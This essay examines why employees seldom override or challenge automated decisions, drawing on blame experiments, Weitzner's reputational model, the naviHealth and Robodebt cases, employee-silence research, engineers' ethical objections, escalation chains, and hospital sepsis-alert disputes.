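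Grayson Baird, who co-wrote the study, said that radiologists have incentives to agree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then undergo unnecessary scans and tests because of this caution.

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) found no clear evidence that people blame a judge more for overriding an algorithm than for following it. American participants were told about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions an algorithm had recommended probation, and in others it had recommended prison. In the first study, which used two samples, people blamed the judge about 9 per cent more for agreeing with the algorithm than for deciding alone, and about 6 per cent more for disagreeing with it. The difference between agreeing and disagreeing was not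 statistically significant, and advice from a probation officer had similar effects. In a second study with about 1,400 people, none of these differences was significant.

Participants differed in ways the average doesn't show. Those who trusted experts most placed about a third more blame on a judge who defied the algorithm than those who trusted experts least. Many also thought that a judge who agreed with the algorithm should have relied more on personal judgement, and those who thought so tended to assign more blame. Judges are expected to use their own judgement, so following the software can look like a failure to do the job. A radiologist who contradicts a flag, however, may look careless. An employer has some influence over which view prevails, since it decides whether to present an output as the normal answer or as one piece of evidence.

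Staff act on the blame they expect, which may differ from the blame they would get. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50 per cent more likely in marginal cases. Albright argues that judges think people will partly blame the recommendation if the decision goes wrong. If so, the judges may be mistaken about the public, and telling them so might change their decisions more than protecting them would.

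Following advice may protect people from punishment about equally whether the advice comes from a machine or a person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants could spend their own money to punish people who had actually behaved selfishly. They punished selfish people less if advice had encouraged selfishness, and more if it had encouraged generosity. The punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a person, although participants held selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI than when they had followed a human. An employee who ignores a colleague's good advice may face much the same reaction as one who ignores good software.

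Other work casts doubt on the idea that employees avoid blame by following software. In four studies reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), about 1,800 people read about mistakes in bank lending, some of them imagining themselves as the employee involved. They held the employee more responsible when the employee's partner was an AI than when the partner was another person, by between 7 and 14 points on a 100-point scale. This seems to be because people think an AI has less freedom to act. The studies were not preregistered, and they compared two kinds of partner instead of two ways of treating a recommendation. Still, they suggest that "the system recommended it" may be a weaker excuse than blaming a colleague.

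The law can also shift blame from software to the person who used it. In an experiment with 199 mock jurors, reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 36 per cent put some of the fault on a generative AI system itself. The jurors then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault in court, and divided the fault again. In 27 to 73 per cent of these cases, depending on the method of counting, some of the AI's share moved to its user or to the victim.

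The evidence supports a limited version of the assumption. People often blame a doctor more for rejecting sound, ordinary advice than for accepting bad advice, but the size of the gap varies, and it may disappear when the advice is unusual or the decision-maker is a judge. Most participants were assessing fictional people in a story and already knew what harm had occurred. None was a manager writing an appraisal, and the experiments did not measure how often each kind of mistake comes to light. Surveys that ask staff why they keep quiet provide closer evidence on that.

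The thesis can still hold without the assumption that the worker is blamed more for one mistake than the other. If both mistakes are equally bad for her, so that *a* equals *c*, her threshold is one half plus *k* / 2*c*, and she overrides only when the output seems more likely wrong than right. An employer that loses far more from a followed error than from a needless override would still get too few overrides.

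### When reputation leads to too many overrides

Gregory Weitzner, an economist at McGill University, shows in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) that a worker's reputation can also be a reason to override the output, not just to leave it alone. In his model, an employee predicts which of two outcomes will happen, with the help of an algorithm whose forecast the manager can also see. Half of employees are highly skilled and predict better than the algorithm, and the rest predict worse. Employees know which group they are in but the manager does not, and each wants to appear highly skilled to the manager.

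Forecasts would be most accurate if skilled employees used their own judgement and the others copied the algorithm. Weitzner proves that this arrangement cannot last. If only skilled employees overrode the algorithm, an override would prove to the manager that an employee was skilled, so the others would want to override too. The manager would then stop treating an override as proof of skill.

In the outcome Weitzner derives instead, skilled employees always report their own view. A less skilled employee who disagrees with the algorithm copies it just often enough that copying and overriding do equally well for his reputation. In one of Weitzner's examples, the less skilled employee is right 55 per cent of the time, the algorithm 60 per cent and the skilled employee 62 per cent. When the less skilled employee disagrees with the algorithm, he copies it only about 1.5 per cent of the time.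 Employees' forecasts are then right about 58.5 per cent of the time on average, so the firm would do better with the algorithm alone.

Weitzner's formulas also give the manager's opinion of the employee after each result. In this example, where the employee and the algorithm started out disagreeing, the manager's estimate that he is highly skilled is:

| | Forecast was right | Forecast was wrong |
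|---|---|---|
| Employee overrode the algorithm | 53.4% | 46.2% |
| Employee copied the algorithm | 52.7% | 45.3% |

The manager thinks slightly better of an employee who overrode the algorithm, whether or not the override was correct. In the threshold model, this would mean that the employee loses more by following the algorithm when it is wrong than by overriding it when it is right, and gains a little from a correct override.

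Some evidence supports this mechanism. Weitzner cites a study in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who relied on computerised recommendations, and another in which 90 per cent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Weitzner acknowledges that the judges may simply have made mistakes. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) tests the mechanism more directly. In its experiment, 450 freelancers were hired to sort images with the help of AI recommendations, and the best performers were offered better-paid work. The specialist who evaluated the freelancers could see how much some of them, chosen at random, had relied on the AI. The paper concludes that workers' concern about their image affects how much they use AI, and treats this as a barrier to adoption.

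Whether concern for reputation makes an employee more or less likely to override an algorithm should depend on the job. Weitzner's model fits an expert who is paid for his judgement, such as a company treasurer who forecasts cash flow. The manager has to see the algorithm's forecast, the employee's forecast and the eventual outcome, whichever forecast was right. The decisions also have to be important and fairly rare, because a manager who sees hundreds of results soon learns who is skilled. An employee who fears that the algorithm will replace him has a particular reason to disagree with it.

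The benefits office has few of these features. The caseworker handles many files, and her manager rarely learns whether a withheld payment should have gone out. Her employer may value speed and consistency more than independent judgement. A correct override is hardly noticed, while a mistaken one can hurt her appraisal, so concern for her reputation is likely to make her override too rarely. The same person could face both pressures. A hospital doctor might want patients to see independent judgement and the hospital's lawyers to see agreement with the software.

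Pay and promotion also affect whether people are willing to override a system. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, studies experts who can avoid a test of their competence by giving vague advice. The model isn't about software, and its experts don't know how competent they are, but the same reasoning applies to overrides. Experts avoid the test if they would lose more from looking incompetent than they would gain from looking brilliant, unless the more specific advice is accurate enough to make up for the risk. Someone in a secure post with flat pay is often in that position, and can avoid the test by following the system. Someone competing for one large promotion may have little to lose and will want to be tested.

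Weitzner considers a remedy close to protection, in which the firm promises a long-term wage that does not depend on performance. Employees would then have no reputation to defend and no reason to override for show. Weitzner doubts that this would work in practice, partly because such contracts would attract less skilled applicants. But in principle it could reduce overrides where staff use them to impress and increase them where staff fear punishment. An employer should therefore not judge such protection by whether the override rate goes up.

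### Targets at naviHealth

In both models, the disadvantage of overriding comes from what people infer or expect. An employer can also create a disadvantage directly by making agreement with the software a performance target. Reporters and former patients' families have accused naviHealth of doing this. The company, which the American health group UnitedHealth bought in 2020, managed older patients' care in nursing homes and at home after they left hospital. Many had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide publicly funded cover.

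Its software, nH Predict, estimated how many days of care a patient would need by comparing them with past patients. According to a November 2023 investigation by the health news outlet STAT, managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the prediction, and later narrowed the margin to 1 per cent. Staff who missed the target reportedly risked discipline or dismissal.

For a predicted stay of 20 days, 3 per cent is about 14 hours and 1 per cent is less than five. If the target applied to an average over many patients, a case manager who let one patient stay longer would have to shorten other stays to make up the time. Either way, staff could hardly use their own judgement about a slow recovery without risking a missed target.

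In the threshold model, *k* includes any penalty for departing from the prediction, whether or not the departure was right. If the discipline a case manager expects outweighs what she would suffer from sending the patient home too early, she never overrides, however sure she is that the patient needs another week. Protection for mistaken overrides would not help her, because the employer also penalises correct ones. She would need the employer to drop the target.

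UnitedHealth denies that the software decides who gets care. It has said that nH Predict is a guide to help inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. This explains who makes the final decision but not how much freedom staff had to depart from the guide, which is the issue with the reported targets.

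In the same month, patients' families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They allege that the company used a flawed AI program to deny care to older patients, and the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states (Payerchin, 2023, *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*). UnitedHealth says the suit has no merit. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, both based on the patients' contracts with the insurer. The case was still under way in late September 2026 and had forced the company to turn over internal information (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

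The account of the targets still rests mainly on STAT's reporting, because a ruling that lets a claim continue does not establish that the facts behind it are true. Internal records could settle much of it, since written targets would show what managers asked for and personnel files would show whether anyone lost a job for missing them. But the contract claims concern what the insurer owed its patients, so even if the families win, the court may never decide whether the company treated its staff fairly.

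### Robodebt's volume of work

Australia's Robodebt scheme also made checking harder, in its case through the volume of cases. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services compared the fortnightly income reported by people on benefits with annual figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person could not explain why, the software spread the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average. Someone who had worked for half the year and properly claimed benefits for the other half could appear to have been earning all year.

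Compliance officers had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, and could ask employers for payslips. They completed about 20,000 reviews a year. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the department expected about 783,000 under the new system in 2016–17. Officers could not investigate most cases at that volume, and the department left the people who received the letters to prove that they owed nothing. Staff later described pressure to meet targets for completed reviews. An officer who took the time to look for payslips did more accurate work but scored worse on completed reviews.

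In the model, such targets raise *k*, because every check takes time that the officer needs for other files. The scheme also kept *a* low. A wrong debt came to light only if the person contested it, and many people paid because they had no old payslips or assumed that the government was right, so an officer could pass hundreds of wrong debts without hearing about any of them. None of this required a manager to threaten anyone, and a rule against retaliation would not have changed it.

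Some staff still objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with managers and in early 2017 wrote to the head of the department, warning that the department was claiming money people did not owe. The scheme continued for more than two years. In the terms used earlier, her main difficulty was a low *p*, the chance that an objection succeeds. She bore the burden of objecting and reached the top of the department, but could not get it to change the system.

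In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that using averaged income in this way did not fit the legislation. Their objection was to the whole system, so compliance officers could not have resolved it by overriding individual decisions. In a court case in November 2019, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. A judge later put the total of such debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people.

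The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that senior officials had failed to act on warnings about its lawfulness. It also heard from front-line staff who had raised concerns without result, and one of its 57 recommendations was to give staff better ways to provide feedback on the programmes they deliver. Feedback would have helped only if staff had had time to find the errors and the people who received it had been willing to stop the scheme.

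## Why staff who see a problem say nothing

The Robodebt scheme continued for more than two years after Colleen Taylor's warning reached the head of her department. A colleague who saw this had a reason to keep quiet, because speaking up did not seem to work. Researchers who study employee silence call this reason futility and distinguish it from fear, the expectation that speaking up will hurt the speaker.

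In the inequality *p* × *b* > *c*, futility is a low *p* and fear is a high *c*. Suppose two caseworkers each put a value of 10 on getting a wrong decision changed. The first thinks an objection has an even chance of success but expects to lose 8 by objecting, so she stays silent (5 against 8). The second expects to lose only 1, mostly in time, but gives her objection a 2 per cent chance, so she stays silent too (0.2 against 1). If the employer cuts both losses by three-quarters, the first caseworker speaks up (5 against 2) but the second still does not (0.2 against 0.25). If the employer instead adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success, the second speaks up (2.2 against 1) but the first does not (7 against 8).

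An employer that mistakes one problem for the other may make matters worse. If staff use a new hotline and get no answer, they have more reason to believe that objecting is pointless.

### The reasons employees give

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that powerful forces in many organisations lead employees to withhold information about potential problems. They treat silence as a collective habit that forms as staff talk to each other, watch what happens to people who object, and come to believe together that speaking up is dangerous or useless. The paper is theoretical, but NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, a plainer account of the same idea, cites an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought that their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

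For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as consulting, finance and advertising to learn how individuals decide to keep quiet. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with a boss even though they thought it was important. Their reasons fell into eight categories, and most people gave more than one.

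| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 who gave it |
|---|---|
| Own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a negative label or image | 30% |
| An organisation closed to upward communication | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Futility | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
| Fear of harming someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive or unapproachable supervisor | 20% |

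Fewer than a quarter mentioned losing a job or a promotion, the fear that a rule against retaliation addresses most directly. More of them worried that people would call them troublemakers, complainers or tattletales.

Milliken and colleagues speculate about how being labelled a troublemaker harms someone's career. Coworkers interpret whatever she does in that light, so even a simple question in a meeting looks like an attack. They trust her less and leave her out of discussions. Without their information and help, she does her job less well, and her career suffers. If her manager then gives her a poor appraisal, it could be accurate. Protection against retaliation would be hard to apply in such a case, because nobody decided to punish her.

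The interviews also suggest that people are selective about what they raise. About a quarter said they could speak only to certain people or about certain issues, and most of them could discuss a specific task but not how the organisation worked in general. A caseworker in this position might readily question a single fraud score but never the model that produced it.

Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. A man at an electronics firm said all his colleagues were frustrated by a system that did not work properly, "but nobody in Texas is responding".

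These 40 people were volunteers from part-time MBA classes at one university, and the researchers offered them entry in a raffle for a restaurant voucher. Part-time MBA students may care about promotion more than most people. Each person accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so the order of the reasons in the table could easily change in another group. The silences mostly concerned colleagues' performance, working methods and pay, not automated decisions.

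### Beliefs that nobody tests

Some people keep quiet without having seen anyone punished or ignored. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for the assumptions behind this in four studies, starting with interviews at a large corporation and continuing with surveys. Employees there were reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. The researchers identified five beliefs that people take for granted:

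- The boss feels attached to the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- An employee needs solid data or a finished solution before speaking.
- An employee should not go over the boss's head.
- An employee should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages a career.

People who hold these beliefs may not feel afraid. Speaking up seems risky to them because it seems out of place. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, a summary for communications staff, quotes the researchers' observation that reluctance can take the form of "a sense of inappropriateness".

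The belief that people need solid data before they speak up particularly hinders someone who doubts an automated decision. A caseworker may have a letter from a refuge and an uneasy feeling about the model, while the model comes with accuracy figures. The belief that staff shouldn't go over the boss's head could keep her from using a dissent channel even if she knows that it exists and that its users have come to no harm.

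According to a summary of the work by Detert and Edmondson, people acquire such rules early in life and apply them without conscious thought, so the rules can keep someone quiet even in a safe workplace. The inequality does not describe this person, because she never weighs *p* against *c*. *A Multi‐Level Approach to Direct and Indirect Relationships between Organizational Voice Climate* similarly criticises the established remedies for silence for assuming that employees deliberately consider how effective and how risky it would be to speak. An employer might do better to change the task. If the form asked every caseworker for the best reason to doubt the score, she could express her doubt by following instructions, without breaking an unwritten rule.

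### How managers rate people who challenge

Researchers can at least partly test the belief that speaking up damages a career by comparing how managers treat people who object with how they treat people who agree. Burris (2012) did this in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, using one field study and two experiments. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* defines challenging voice as speaking up to change accepted policies or practices, and supportive voice as speaking up to defend them. It reports that the field study used data from 281 store managers and their supervisors in 281 restaurants.

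Burris found that the more people challenge, the worse managers think they perform and the less likely managers are to endorse their ideas. UT Austin's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009) describes an earlier version of the work, in which challengers also came across as less competent, less dedicated and more threatening than people who supported the status quo. According to the article, the research shows that workers who fear repercussions are not just being paranoid.

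The restaurant data alone could not show whether managers were being unfair, because the people who challenged most might really have been doing worse work. Experiments help because the researcher decides who challenges and who supports.

The finding about ideas is as important as the one about ratings. If managers are less willing to adopt a proposal because it challenges them, a challenge has both a higher *c* and a lower *p* than a supportive remark, so the objector has good reason both to fear speaking up and to think it futile. This should discourage staff from asking to withdraw the model more than from releasing one payment. A manager may see the release as ordinary casework, whereas the request to withdraw challenges a policy that the manager may have helped to introduce.

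Other research has found that speaking up is rewarded. In *Constructive challenge*, 216 people acted as managers and watched simulated subordinates who differed in how well they worked, how much they helped others and how much they spoke up. Speaking up increased the rewards that participants recommended, including promotion, independently of the other two factors. The two results can both be right, because "voice" can mean anything from suggesting a way to save time to attacking a policy, and a manager may welcome the first and resent the second. The participants also had no policy to defend and would never have to work with the subordinates.

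An employee and a manager may disagree about how much the employee speaks up. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* examines this disagreement and how it relates to performance ratings and involuntary departures. A caseworker may remember giving a warning that her manager took for small talk. She could then conclude that warnings are futile, when her manager never realized she had given one.

### How often retaliation follows

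A poor rating in an experiment is less serious than losing a job. Surveys could show how often people who report a problem suffer for it, but many measure how safe people feel instead. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. In it, 28 per cent of employees had seen AI tools at work produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased, and three in ten felt unsafe raising such problems with their employer because they feared retaliation. The second figure measures fear, and it could be the same whether employers punished half of all reports or none.

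A survey that asks people who reported a problem what happened next comes closer to measuring the risk of retaliation, but self-selection distorts its results in two opposite ways. Suppose 1,000 employees notice a problem. Of these, 800 have tolerant managers, who would retaliate against one objector in ten, and 200 have harsh managers, who would retaliate against six in ten. If everyone objected, 200 people, or 20 per cent, would face retaliation.

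But employees usually have some idea of what their manager is like. If half of those with tolerant managers object, but only a tenth of those with harsh managers do, there are 420 objectors, and 52 of them, about 12 per cent, suffer retaliation. The 580 who kept quiet would have faced a risk of about 26 per cent, so the experience of people who spoke up makes the workplace look safer than it is for the rest.

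The second distortion arises when people choose whether to answer the survey. If objectors who suffered are three times as likely to respond as those who did not, the rate among respondents rises from 12 to about 30 per cent. An employer could reduce this distortion by following up everyone who made a report, but it would still learn nothing about those who never made one, and it would still find it hard to tell which later setbacks were retaliation.

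AIWI, a nonprofit that works to improve protection for employees in AI, has developed a survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks about barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. Participants need not say where they work, so the organisers include questions that only insiders should be able to answer. Anonymity may attract frightened staff who would ignore their employer's own questionnaire, but the respondents will still be self-selected.

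### When the fear is mistaken

Employees could be more afraid than the facts warrant. Milliken and colleagues cite psychological research in which frightened people recall mainly information that fits their fear, and so may overestimate how likely a bad outcome is. An employee might, for example, remember one objector who was sacked and forget five who came to no harm.

Suppose the caseworker believes that half of those who challenge the fraud score suffer for it, when the true share is one in twenty. Her decision depends on the retaliation she expects, so the wrong holds affecting the women in the refuge stay in place, just as they would if her manager really were vindictive. A mistaken fear therefore prevents oversight as much as a justified one, but it calls for a different remedy. Stronger penalties for retaliation would do little in an office where it is already rare, and the caseworker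 instead needs evidence that it is rare.

She is unlikely to come across that evidence by herself. If she says nothing, she cannot find out how her manager would react, and she hears more about objections that went badly than about those that went well. One woman whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed kept quiet because a coworker had already raised the matter and the boss had answered, "you got what you deserved". When a manager quietly accepts an objection and corrects the file, staff have no story to pass on. An employer could publish objections that led to a change, with the objectors' consent, and report what happened to the people who made them.

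But an employer should not assume that its staff's fears are unfounded, because Burris's results suggest that many of them have good reason to be afraid. If a company reassures people falsely, the first person who believes it and speaks up suffers for it, and her colleagues will be harder to convince the next time.

### Psychological safety and protection

Amy Edmondson, one of the researchers who studied taken-for-granted beliefs, also made the idea of psychological safety well known through her research on teams. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that speaking up is safe. Protection instead limits what can happen to someone who objects, whether or not her team believes in it.

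A team can have psychological safety without protection, or protection without psychological safety. Caseworkers who like their manager may feel perfectly safe even though a committee they never meet decides their promotions and dislikes objectors. In another office, the employer may strictly enforce its rule against retaliation, but staff say nothing because they remember a previous manager. Psychological safety reduces the harm a caseworker expects from challenging a decision, and only that expectation influences whether she speaks. Protection reduces the harm she actually faces, so it can still help her if someone wants to punish her afterwards, when her team's beliefs cannot.

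Psychological safety also depends on particular people. A reorganisation or a new manager can end it within weeks, and staff may not feel safe with people outside the team who read the objection. Neither psychological safety nor protection from retaliation makes speaking up less futile, since people can feel free to tell a manager anything and still know that the manager will do nothing.

Getting on well with the boss is not enough to make staff speak up. The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships* found that employees who felt they had a strong relationship with their leader did not raise more challenging concerns, and that leaders were no more receptive to them, though the researchers had expected both. An employee may hold back for fear of spoiling a relationship she values. More than a quarter of Milliken's interviewees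 gave a similar reason.

### Software engineers with ethical concerns

Most software engineers seem willing to build things that others might refuse, even though many are well paid and can find another job, which ought to make it easier for them to object than for caseworkers. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a survey of 421 developers that the research firm RIWI carried out in 2024 and scholars in Oslo analysed. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74 per cent would build a feature that restricts "certain human freedoms or liberties". The scholars warn that resisting can be "career-limiting". The 74 per cent will include people who see nothing wrong with a surveillance feature if it improves security, so we cannot tell from the figure how many were hiding an objection.

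The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes in-depth interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers readily identified problems such as unfair automated decisions, and many could describe safeguards they wanted but felt unable to introduce. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the research, said they worked in organisations where "raising concerns costs you professionally". They also described deadlines and rewards that favour speed, which would discourage even engineers who did not fear reprisal. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes an "individualization of risk" among people who champion AI ethics in organisations, meaning that they personally bear the risk of pressing for change.

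In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed accounts. They collected 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. They recruited through Twitter, engineers' message boards and the blog of the programming site Stack Overflow, and asked whether people had ever had ethical concerns about software they were asked to work on. The study shows what can happen after an engineer has such a concern, but not how common these concerns are, because people with a story to tell were more likely to answer.

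The scope of a concern made a large difference. One engineer's firm acted on an objection that helped it do what it already wanted to do, but not on one that got in the way. He first noticed an error in a safety simulation for construction cranes, at a time when accidents had made everyone nervous. The firm investigated at once and found a data entry mistake. On another project, a client told him to round down GPS coordinates in software that assessed whether properties qualified for insurance, which would have denied some people cover. He proposed that the software return "maybe" for properties near a boundary, so that someone could check them. The client said she didn't care, and his manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he did not do the work. He decided to quit.

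Engineers who were concerned about the whole business had even less hope of changing anything. One, at a payday lender, said objecting would have amounted to asking the founders to close the company.

Speaking up also had very different consequences for people under the same rules. Respondents found it easier to act if they had savings, few debts or parents who would take them in, and one no longer needed his salary because he had inherited life insurance money. An engineer on an American work visa may have to leave the country if he does not find another job quickly. One interviewee in the aid sector had a contract that ruled out dismissal. The director acknowledged this, then pointed out that the sector was small and that the interviewee's career in it was "pretty much over". The contract protected the interviewee's job but did not limit what other employers might hear.

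Some respondents also found it harder to raise a concern because their boss was pleasant. One man found it easier when he worked remotely, because he then cared less about his manager's opinion.

Some engineers did get their way. One refused to install a rushed update to hospital software and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Another engineer worried that a face identification system would be used for surveillance. He steered the project towards the simpler task of checking whether two pictures show the same person, arguing that the team was too short of staff for anything harder. Presenting his concern as a staffing problem made it safer to raise and more likely to succeed. But if others do the same, a company's records will show few ethical objections even where its engineers have many.

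Raising a problem can be futile even when nobody threatens the person who raises it. One engineer's boss wanted a workplace app to show where employees were at all times. Most of them had installed it on their own phones. The engineer suggested turning off tracking when people left the site. His manager agreed that the firm should not monitor their comings and goings, but said the change was too much work and refused to sign it off. Nobody had punished the engineer or disputed his point, so protection against retaliation would not have helped him. He needed someone other than that manager who could approve the change.

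## When every objection must pass through one person

The engineer who wanted to limit tracking in a workplace app needed one manager's approval, and that manager refused. When every challenge must pass through the same person, that person is a single point of escalation. This can work well if the person is attentive, well informed and willing to give superiors bad news, but otherwise staff have nowhere else to take an objection.

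The gatekeeper is often responsible for the decision being challenged. A manager who brought the fraud model into the benefits office has to admit a mistake, at least to himself, before he forwards a complaint about the model.

He may also be absent or overloaded. If forty requests reach him each week and he has time to read ten, he can forward at most a quarter of them, however fair he is. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes Susan, a nurse who has to work a shift she had asked not to work. All week she could find nobody on staff who could override the scheduling software. Susan is fictional, a composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how common it is.

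Finally, he may soften the message before passing it on. A caseworker's complaint that the model is withholding money from women in refuges could reach the executives as "some questions from staff about recent changes of address", and would still appear as delivered in a log of forwarded objections.

### Chains and second routes

Suppose each manager forwards or accepts a valid objection half the time, independently of the others. A valid objection then has a 12.5 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of getting past three managers in a row. Even if each manager forwarded 80 per cent of valid objections, only about half would get past all three.

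A second route can raise a caseworker's chance of success. Suppose she can go to either of two people who can each grant her request, and each has a 50 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the other. If she tries both, she fails only when both refuse. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent, so she succeeds 75 per cent of the time. But if both routes end at the same person, her chance of success is at most 50 per cent.

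| Arrangement | Chance that a valid objection succeeds |
|---|---|
| One gatekeeper | 50% |
| Three gatekeepers in a row | 12.5% |
| Two independent gatekeepers, and staff try both | 75% |
| Two routes to the same gatekeeper, both of which always deliver the objection | 50% |
| Two routes to the same gatekeeper, each of which delivers it half the time | 37.5% |

The figure of 75 per cent assumes that the second gatekeeper decides independently and that staff use the second route. If the second gatekeeper instead asks the first and adopts his answer eight times out of ten, an objection the first has refused has only a 10 per cent chance with the second, and the total falls to 55 per cent. If the second gatekeeper does decide independently but only one in ten of those refused tries again, the total is 52.5 per cent, barely better than with one gatekeeper.

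A low chance of success also discourages people from objecting. Suppose 1,000 employees each notice a valid problem and value its correction at 10, while the cost of objecting varies evenly among them from 0 to 10. Employees object only if *p* × *b* > *c*, so when *p* is 50 per cent, half of them object and 250 succeed. With three managers in a row, *p* falls to 12.5 per cent, so only 125 people object and about 16 succeed. Reducing the chance of success to a quarter therefore reduces the number of corrections to a sixteenth.

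The executives above those three managers would hear of 16 of the 1,000 problems. They could not find most of the others by auditing the managers' refusals, because 875 employees never objected. They might take the small number of complaints as a sign that the system works well. Real employees don't know *p* exactly, but they can estimate it from what happened to colleagues.

### Sepsis alerts in two hospitals

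Many American hospitals use software to flag patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that is best treated early. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, recounts what Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told the Wall Street Journal about one alert. She was sure it was wrong because the software had not taken her patient's leukaemia into account. She said that hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol, that she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs, and the test was negative.

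The hospital described its rules differently. It told the newspaper that it recommends drawing blood after an alert but does not require it, and that it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care". It said a nurse who feels strongly that the protocol doesn't suit a patient should use her clinical judgement and contact the doctor.

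Both accounts could be sincere. If the hospital is right about its policy, Beebe was mistaken about the danger, but she still drew the blood. One negative test also doesn't prove that the protocol is bad. Missing a case of sepsis can be fatal, so a hospital might reasonably want a blood test after every alert even if most alerts are false.

Other nurses also report needing permission. National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24 per cent said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of these roughly 250 nurses, 34 per cent said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor to override the algorithm, twice the 17 per cent who said they could override it themselves. Another 31 per cent said they could not override it. The union has a stake in disputes over hospital technology, and the survey recorded what nurses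 believed about the rules.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a dispute over an automated alert at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman had just arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who supervises the other nurses on a shift, told a nurse named Adam Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not cope with that much fluid, some of which might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction, and Hart refused.

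A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. A hospital spokesperson declined to comment on the case but said the hospital sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its care teams' judgement.

The account is Hart's own, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists only this one report, with no exact date and no named developer for the alert. If it is accurate, the patient benefited from a second route for the objection that nobody had planned. If the doctor had been in another room, the charge nurse would have been the only person in the conversation with authority over the treatment, and could have asked someone else to give the fluids.

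Hart did have one advantage over the caseworker in the benefits office. The protocol needed a nurse to carry it out, so he could delay it by doing nothing. The fraud software withholds a payment by itself, so the payment stays on hold if the caseworker does nothing.

Beebe later used a second route, set up in advance, to question a whole system. In 2023 UC Davis introduced the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs and sends alerts. Beebe was also a union representative, and the union's contract let her request a formal discussion with the hospital's leaders before the launch. Nurses asked how the device would work on different body types and how quickly they would have to respond. According to Beebe, the leaders had few clear answers, and she felt they saw the nurses as resistant to technology. The hospital dropped the device after a pilot of about a year, saying its alerts offered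 no clear advantage over existing monitors. The contract got the nurses a meeting that no ward manager could block, but the hospital seems to have dropped the device because of the pilot's results.

### The requests for pictures of Columbia

The space shuttle *Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003. The next day, engineers reviewing film of the launch saw that a large piece of foam from the fuel tank had hit the left wing. The film didn't show how badly the foam had damaged the wing, so they wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which ran the public inquiry into the accident, traces what happened to this idea in *Decision-making during the flight*.

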